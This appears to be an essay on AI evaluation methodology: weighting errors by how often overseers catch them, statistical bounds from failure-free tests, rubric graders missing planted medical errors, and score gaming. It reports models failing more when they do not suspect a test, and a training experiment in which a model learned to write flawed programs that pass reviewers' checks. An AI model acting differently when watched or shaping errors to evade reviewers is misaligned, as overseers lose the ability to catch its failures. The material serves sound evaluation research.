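Testers could use such readings to measure how suspicion affects the failure rate. They could run each scenario in two versions, one with more realistic details. Suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of the original runs and fails 3% of them, but suspects a test in only 50% of the realistic runs and fails 9%. If the details affect failures only through suspicion, the model fails about 2.5% of the time when it suspects a test and 15.5% when it doesn't. The 15.5% rate is the one that matters to users. Testers could calculate both rates for each type of failure to find out which types the original test had hidden.

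## How could an evaluation score the shape of errors?

Testers who have sorted a system's failures by type still have to decide which system is better. Suppose they run two systems on the same 1,000 cases. System A makes 20 errors, of which 18 are familiar and 2 are alien. System B makes 12, of which 4 are familiar and 8 are alien. All the errors are equally severe, so B is clearly better by error rate. If each alien error counts $w$ times as much as a familiar one, A scores $18+2w$ and B scores $4+8w$. The two scores are equal when

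$$w = \frac{18-4}{8-2} = \frac{14}{6} \approx 2.3$$

and A wins with any larger weight.

How odd the errors look is no guide to the right weight. When severity is equal, the weight should be the share of alien errors that overseers miss divided by the share of familiar errors that they miss:

| Catch rate, familiar errors | Catch rate, alien errors | Justified weight | A's uncaught errors | B's uncaught errors |
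|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 80% | 2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 75% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 50% | 5 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

A change of five percentage points in one catch rate reverses the ranking, so evaluators have to measure the weight. The measurement doesn't have to be very precise, because near the point where the ranking flips, almost the same number of errors get past overseers with either system, and choosing the wrong one does little harm. A bad guess can do more harm: if overseers catch both kinds of error equally well but the evaluator uses a weight of 5, the evaluator will choose A, and two-thirds more errors will get past overseers than with B.

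### Measuring what overseers catch

The direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant known errors and count how many of them people correct. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this on a small scale in *EduPanel*, using an AI system that grades teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The participants said how far they agreed with each score and could revise their own ratings.

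The researchers altered 34 scores but had to discard eight, for reasons such as disagreement among the experts about the right score. The experts' agreement ratings separated the other 26 from sound scores moderately well. Given one altered score and one sound one, the ratings would pick out the altered one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dong and colleagues separately checked whether experts moved their own ratings towards the false score. Other evaluators should include this check, because a reviewer who doubts an output but approves it anyway hasn't caught the error.

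To set a weight, an evaluator would plant familiar and alien errors of matching severity and compare how often overseers catch each kind. This could take many errors. In the example, the ranking flips when overseers catch about 77% of alien errors. If the true rate is 80%, the evaluator would need to plant roughly 550 alien errors to distinguish it from that threshold with 95% confidence, even if they already knew the catch rate for familiar errors.

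Sometimes an evaluator can measure the catch rate for familiar errors and skip planting alien ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If overseers catch a third of familiar errors, they miss two-thirds, so they can miss equally severe alien errors at most 1.5 times as often. That means an alien error can't justify a weight above 1.5, which is below 2.3, so B is the better choice.

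Replacing human reviewers with AI judges would be cheaper but could give errors the wrong weight. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that AI judges were especially bad at noticing what a clinical note had left out. Five kinds of remedy, including more votes and reworded prompts, didn't make them good enough to use. The physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. An evaluator who relied on AI judges would therefore overestimate how much harder omissions are for people to catch than other errors.

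### Comparing the designs

The uncaught-error rate is one of several ways to take error shape into account. Each needs different data and can mislead in its own way:

| Design | What it measures | Data it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity weights | Average damage per case | A severity rating for every error | Many small successes can offset a disaster |
| Uncaught-error rate | Errors that get past overseers | Planted errors, real overseers and reliable answers | It goes out of date when the system or the overseers change |
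| Correlation across copies | Whether failures come together | Many runs of several copies on the same cases | A system that always fails looks perfectly consistent |
| Worst-case or tail score | Damage in the worst runs or under attack | Very many runs, or skilled attackers | It depends on a few runs, or on how hard the attackers tried |
| Limit on one behaviour | How often a named failure occurs | Many trials that could trigger the failure | It misses failures that nobody named |

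Severity weights are the most common way to score the shape of errors. They can change how models rank even if scorers don't consider whether the errors are alien. In *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, human scorers recorded 466 errors by four models. GPT-5.6 made the fewest errors but didn't get the best average score, partly because some of its errors were severe.

An evaluation's score depends heavily on how much more it counts severe errors than mild ones. NOHARM counts a severe error in medical advice 24 times as much as a mild one, while Rabanser and colleagues count a high-severity violation by an agent four times as much as a low-severity one. On their scale, an agent that commits one high-severity violation in 100 tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as an agent that commits four low-severity ones. Most banks would consider one leak of customers' data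 worse than four badly formatted statements.

*ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of programs that extract text and tables from documents, adds a cap on each page's score, equal to 1 minus the penalties for serious errors. Suppose a program copies 199 of 200 numbers correctly but gets the total wrong. Its average is 99.5%, but if the penalty for a wrong total is 0.4, it can score at most 60%.

*ParseBench-2* also tests its own scoring rules by introducing 240 types of error and 90 harmless variations, then checking whether the scores respond as intended. A critical error, for example, has to lower the score by at least ten points. This is a good check for any severity score, though the severity levels are still the developers' own judgement. The levels also partly reflect how visible an error is, since a "major" error leaves a gap that the reader can see. An evaluator who multiplied these weights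 by the share of errors missed would therefore count visibility twice.

Correlation is harder to measure than severity because it requires repeated runs. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times. With so few runs, an agent can look consistent by chance. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0 on their consistency measure, but over five runs it will average 0.2. An agent that fails every task every time will score a perfect 1, so the measure means little without the failure rate. Estimating the effective number of systems requires results from every copy or model on the same cases, and measuring error consistency requires human results on the same cases.

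Tail scores are most useful when a few failures cause most of the damage. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic. Suppose 999 in 1,000 failures cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million. The true average is about $1,100, but an evaluator who examines 100 failures has a 90% chance of seeing none of the expensive ones and reporting an average of $100. Reporting the cost of the worst 1% of failures wouldn't help this evaluator, who hasn't seen an expensive one. It would help someone with data on 100,000 failures, of which about 100 would be expensive.

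Setting a limit on a single behaviour avoids having to choose weights. For example, a regulator can require that robotaxis enter fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes without deciding how many scratched bumpers are as bad as entering one closed lane.

### When a test finds no failures

For rare errors, a test will often find no failures at all. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails with probability $p$, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

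$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Proving a very low failure rate therefore takes very many trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this point to work by Littlewood and Strigini in 1993.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses all of them could still comply with up to 0.57% of such requests, or one in 174. A model that complies with one in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing the whole test. To reduce that chance below 5%, testers would need about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 for a model that complies with one in 10,000.

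Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. A model that complied with 1% of harmful requests would get through AdvBench without a failure only about 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. But it is a mistake to treat that result as evidence against much rarer failures.

Even 3/n is often too low, because test prompts are rarely independent. Many are variations on the same template. If the prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts give only as much information as about 274 independent ones, and the bound rises from about 0.6% to 1.1%. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and recommends modeling the groups statistically when the correlation is large.

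Developers don't always publish enough for a reader to work out the bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer gives neither the number of trials nor the rounding rule. For example, one failure in 300 trials is 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent.

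The bound also grows if testers want to rule out many kinds of error at once. Suppose they watch for 100 named kinds of error and see none in n trials. To have 95% confidence that all 100 bounds hold together, a standard correction raises each bound from 3/n to about 7.6/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops methods for outcomes that have not yet appeared in a sample.

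Small counts are noisy even when they aren't zero. System A made two alien errors and System B made eight. If both systems had the same rate of alien errors, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Multiplying these counts by a weight also multiplies the noise.

Evaluators can learn more from a better search for failures than from a larger sample of prompts. Suppose a team of experts can get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails on a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a model would have to answer about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to shift the odds between failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 by the same factor. But if the team also succeeded against 90% of safe models, its failure would not change the odds. Evaluators can only learn the team's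 success rate by testing the team on models they already know to be unsafe, and Kaur says that almost no laboratory reports this rate.

Evaluators could look for alien errors in the same way. For instance, testing a speech-recognition model on silent recordings will reveal far more invented sentences than testing it on clear speech. The error rate won't apply to ordinary use, but the test will show whether the problem exists.

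### Errors that nobody listed

All of this assumes that the evaluator will recognise a failure. Medical benchmarks often rely on a rubric, a list of points written in advance, such as "tells the patient to seek emergency care". A model checks each answer against the list. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer contains a serious error.

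In one study, OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three medical benchmarks. The researchers listed 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, fabricated evidence, treatments that are unsafe for the particular patient, and advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care. Two models selected the kinds that could fit each answer, and a third rewrote the answer to include one error while changing as little else as possible. Automatic checks rejected edits that were too large or medically trivial. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, then assessed 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or care.

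The grading model scored the original and altered answers separately against the same rubric:

| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

On all three benchmarks, the most common result was no change. HealthBench Professional did worst, probably in part because its rubrics average about two points per question, while HealthBench's average more than eleven.

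The rubrics worked best for errors that their writers could foresee. On HealthBench, the original answer outscored the altered one in 73% of pairs where the altered answer wrongly told the patient to wait. The figure was only 20% for wrong doses and 16% for wrong thresholds, such as a blood pressure target. In the paper's opening example, a hundredfold overdose leaves the score unchanged. Yet every reviewer who saw the dose and threshold errors thought they could change the patient's care.

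The rubrics missed these errors because nobody can list every number an answer might contain, not because the errors were alien. Doctors also write down wrong doses. The rubrics did about as badly on fabricated evidence, arguably the most alien of the 13 kinds of error. The original answer scored higher in 19% of those pairs, and the altered answer scored higher in 16%.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. When they added a point to the rubric for each kind of error, the grader caught 91% of the fabricated evidence but also flagged real studies as fabricated, particularly ones published after its training data ended. They also searched for evidence to check the claims in 380 pairs of answers with tied scores. This flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but also claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those originals, so some of the flags may have been right.

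Errors that a model plants on request may differ from those that models make on their own. Still, an answer can get a perfect rubric score and include a lethal dose. Evaluators who use rubrics should also have experts read a sample of answers without the rubric.

### A limit on strangeness

Paul Humphreys proposed a limit on strangeness that rejects any system whose output could ever be too far from the truth. Applying this limit doesn't require a list of errors. Humphreys meant it as an amendment to reliabilism, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider it as a rule for choosing medical AI systems.

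Let $g(x)$ be the system's output for an input $x$, and let $t(x)$ be the correct output. If $d$ is the distance between two outputs, based on people's judgements of similarity, and $\delta$ is the threshold, evaluators accept a system only if

$$d(g(x), t(x)) \le \delta \quad \text{for every input } x$$

For the pet classifier, people might put a malamute at distance 1 from a husky, a Persian cat at 6 and a teapot at 10. With a threshold of 3, the program could confuse lookalike breeds and still pass, but it would fail if it labelled even one husky as a Persian cat.

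Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no finite test can show that a system meets this condition, and they also doubt that the rule would change much about what developers already do.

Evaluations would change a little, because developers would have to record how far each wrong answer was from the truth. If the standard set a maximum rate of threshold crossings instead of requiring that they never happen, 3,000 independent tests without a crossing would give 95% confidence that fewer than one output in 1,000 crosses the threshold on similar inputs. This guarantee is much weaker than the one Humphreys wanted, and it wouldn't protect against an attacker who chooses the inputs.

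Restricting the possible answers provides the full guarantee only if someone also controls the inputs. A program that can only name breeds of dog will never call a husky a teapot, but it will still name a breed when shown a picture of a teapot.

Their other objection, that the rule would favour less accurate systems, depends on how much harm strange errors do. Suppose one system makes 10 errors per 1,000 patients, one of which crosses the threshold, and another makes 30, none of which do. The rule selects the second system, accepting 20 more errors to avoid one strange one. If the other errors all do equal harm, this is worthwhile only if the strange error does more than 21 times as much harm as any one of them. Such errors may exist, but an evaluator who knew about one could limit it directly on the grounds of severity.

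The distance itself is also a problem, because errors that look similar can have very different consequences. An early melanoma can look a lot like a harmless mole, so people might place the two close together. The rule would then allow mistaking a melanoma for a mole, one of the most dangerous mistakes in dermatology, while forbidding a harmless confusion between two benign growths that look nothing alike. Experts could base the distance on treatment instead of appearance, but the rule would then limit how severe errors are rather than how strange they are.

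### Training a model to sort errors

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, whose pet classifier was discussed earlier, try to correct alien errors automatically. In their method, an ordinary image classifier gives a probability for each label. A second model uses only these probabilities to predict whether the top label is wrong. If so, a third model predicts whether the error is "human-like", such as mistaking one cat breed for another, or "non-human", such as mistaking a cat for a dog. If the third model predicts a non-human error, the program switches to the most probable label for the other species. Otherwise it keeps the original label.

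The second and third models are sets of small decision trees, in which each tree corrects mistakes left by the earlier ones. Both models learn from the classifier's outputs on its own training images. This may be a weakness, since classifiers usually make fewer mistakes on images they have already seen, and those mistakes may not be typical.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tested the method on pets, skin lesions and prostate tissue. For the medical images, a non-human error meant confusing benign with malignant:

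| | Pets | Skin lesions | Prostate tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 18,500 | 1,512 | 2,122 |
| "Non-human" errors, before and after | 1,843 → 1,702 | 220 → 145 | 191 → 167 |
| "Human-like" errors, before and after | 2,437 → 2,435 | 94 → 105 | 479 → 487 |
| Accuracy, before and after | 76.9% → 77.6% | 79.2% → 83.5% | 68.4% → 69.2% |
| Malignant cases called benign | – | 67 → 70 | 136 → 115 |
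| Benign cases called malignant | – | 153 → 75 | 55 → 52 |

The method reduced non-human errors on all three sets and slightly improved accuracy, so it didn't simply replace those errors with humanlike ones. The extra models added less than 2% to the running time.

Non-human errors on skin lesions fell by 34%, but missed cancers rose from 67 to 70. The whole improvement came from false alarms, which fell by 78. The change is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is less than 26 times as bad as a false alarm. It could well be worse than that, because a missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm may mean an unnecessary biopsy. The prostate results are more encouraging, because missed cancers fell by 21.

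Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also welcome the rise in human-like errors on the medical images as a sign that the method turned dangerous mistakes into milder ones. On skin lesions, however, the increase was entirely among benign growths, while confusion between types of cancer fell slightly, from 30 cases to 27.

A simpler model, trained only to separate benign from malignant skin lesions, was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the full method and 85.5% for the original classifier. On prostate tissue, the error detector's predictions had a correlation of only 0.09 with the truth, and about half of its alarms were false.

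Neither of the added models learns from human answers, which is the larger problem for scoring alien errors. Training a model to recognise such errors would require showing the same images to competent people and recording their mistakes.

That would be expensive, because the rule of three applies to people too. If 20 dermatologists look at an image and none makes the classifier's mistake, up to 14% of dermatologists might still make it. To establish that fewer than 1% would, evaluators would need about 300 dermatologists, none of whom made the mistake. They could reasonably do this for a few important errors, but not for thousands.

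### Training errors to look human

If evaluators overcame these difficulties and published a score for the shape of errors, developers would try to improve it, and they could do so without making their systems safer.

With a weight of 2.5, System B scores $4 + 8 \times 2.5 = 24$. If its developer trains it until its eight alien errors look humanlike, but doesn't remove any, the score halves to 12. If overseers then catch 60% of the disguised errors, compared with 75% of the originals, the number of uncaught errors rises from 2.4 to 3.6 per 1,000 cases, so the harm increases by half even though the score has improved.

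For example, if the developer of a legal research tool penalised it for inventing court cases, it might learn to cite real cases that don't support the argument. Lawyers sometimes do this too, and it is harder to catch because anyone who looks up the case will find that it exists.

Developers could cause this problem with good intentions. Xu and colleagues suggest adding their measures of error similarity to a model's training objective to make its mistakes more like people's. Some models might improve because they learn to rely on the same features as people. But the class-level measure compares only the wrong answers, so a model could also score better by changing which wrong answers it gives, without getting any more questions right.

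Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows how training on a narrow check can go wrong. Reviewers typically tested each program with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, the model sometimes wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the reviewers tried. The share of programs that reviewers misjudged rose from 31% to 46%. The researchers also tested a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had detected deliberately trained flaws almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on these unintended errors.

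The simplest safeguard is to publish the counts along with the score. Anyone could then see that System B made 12 errors both before and after the extra training. Developers should also keep the score, the test cases and the people who act as overseers out of training. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold the test sets under controlled access, and that developers register their harm categories, sampling methods and decision rules before they see any results.

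Evaluators also need to remeasure catch rates after each round of training, using errors the current model makes. If a model no longer produces illegal chess positions, they would be a poor test of its overseers.

The best protection against developers disguising errors is to score uncaught errors directly. Evaluators could take a random sample of outputs that overseers had approved and have specialists check each one thoroughly. If they found 10 errors among 500 approved outputs, the uncaught rate would be about 2%. Disguising errors would raise this rate, provided that the specialists could still recognise them. Given enough time, they could recognise an error in a citation or a drug dose, but perhaps not in a judgement about whether a future AI system will be safe.
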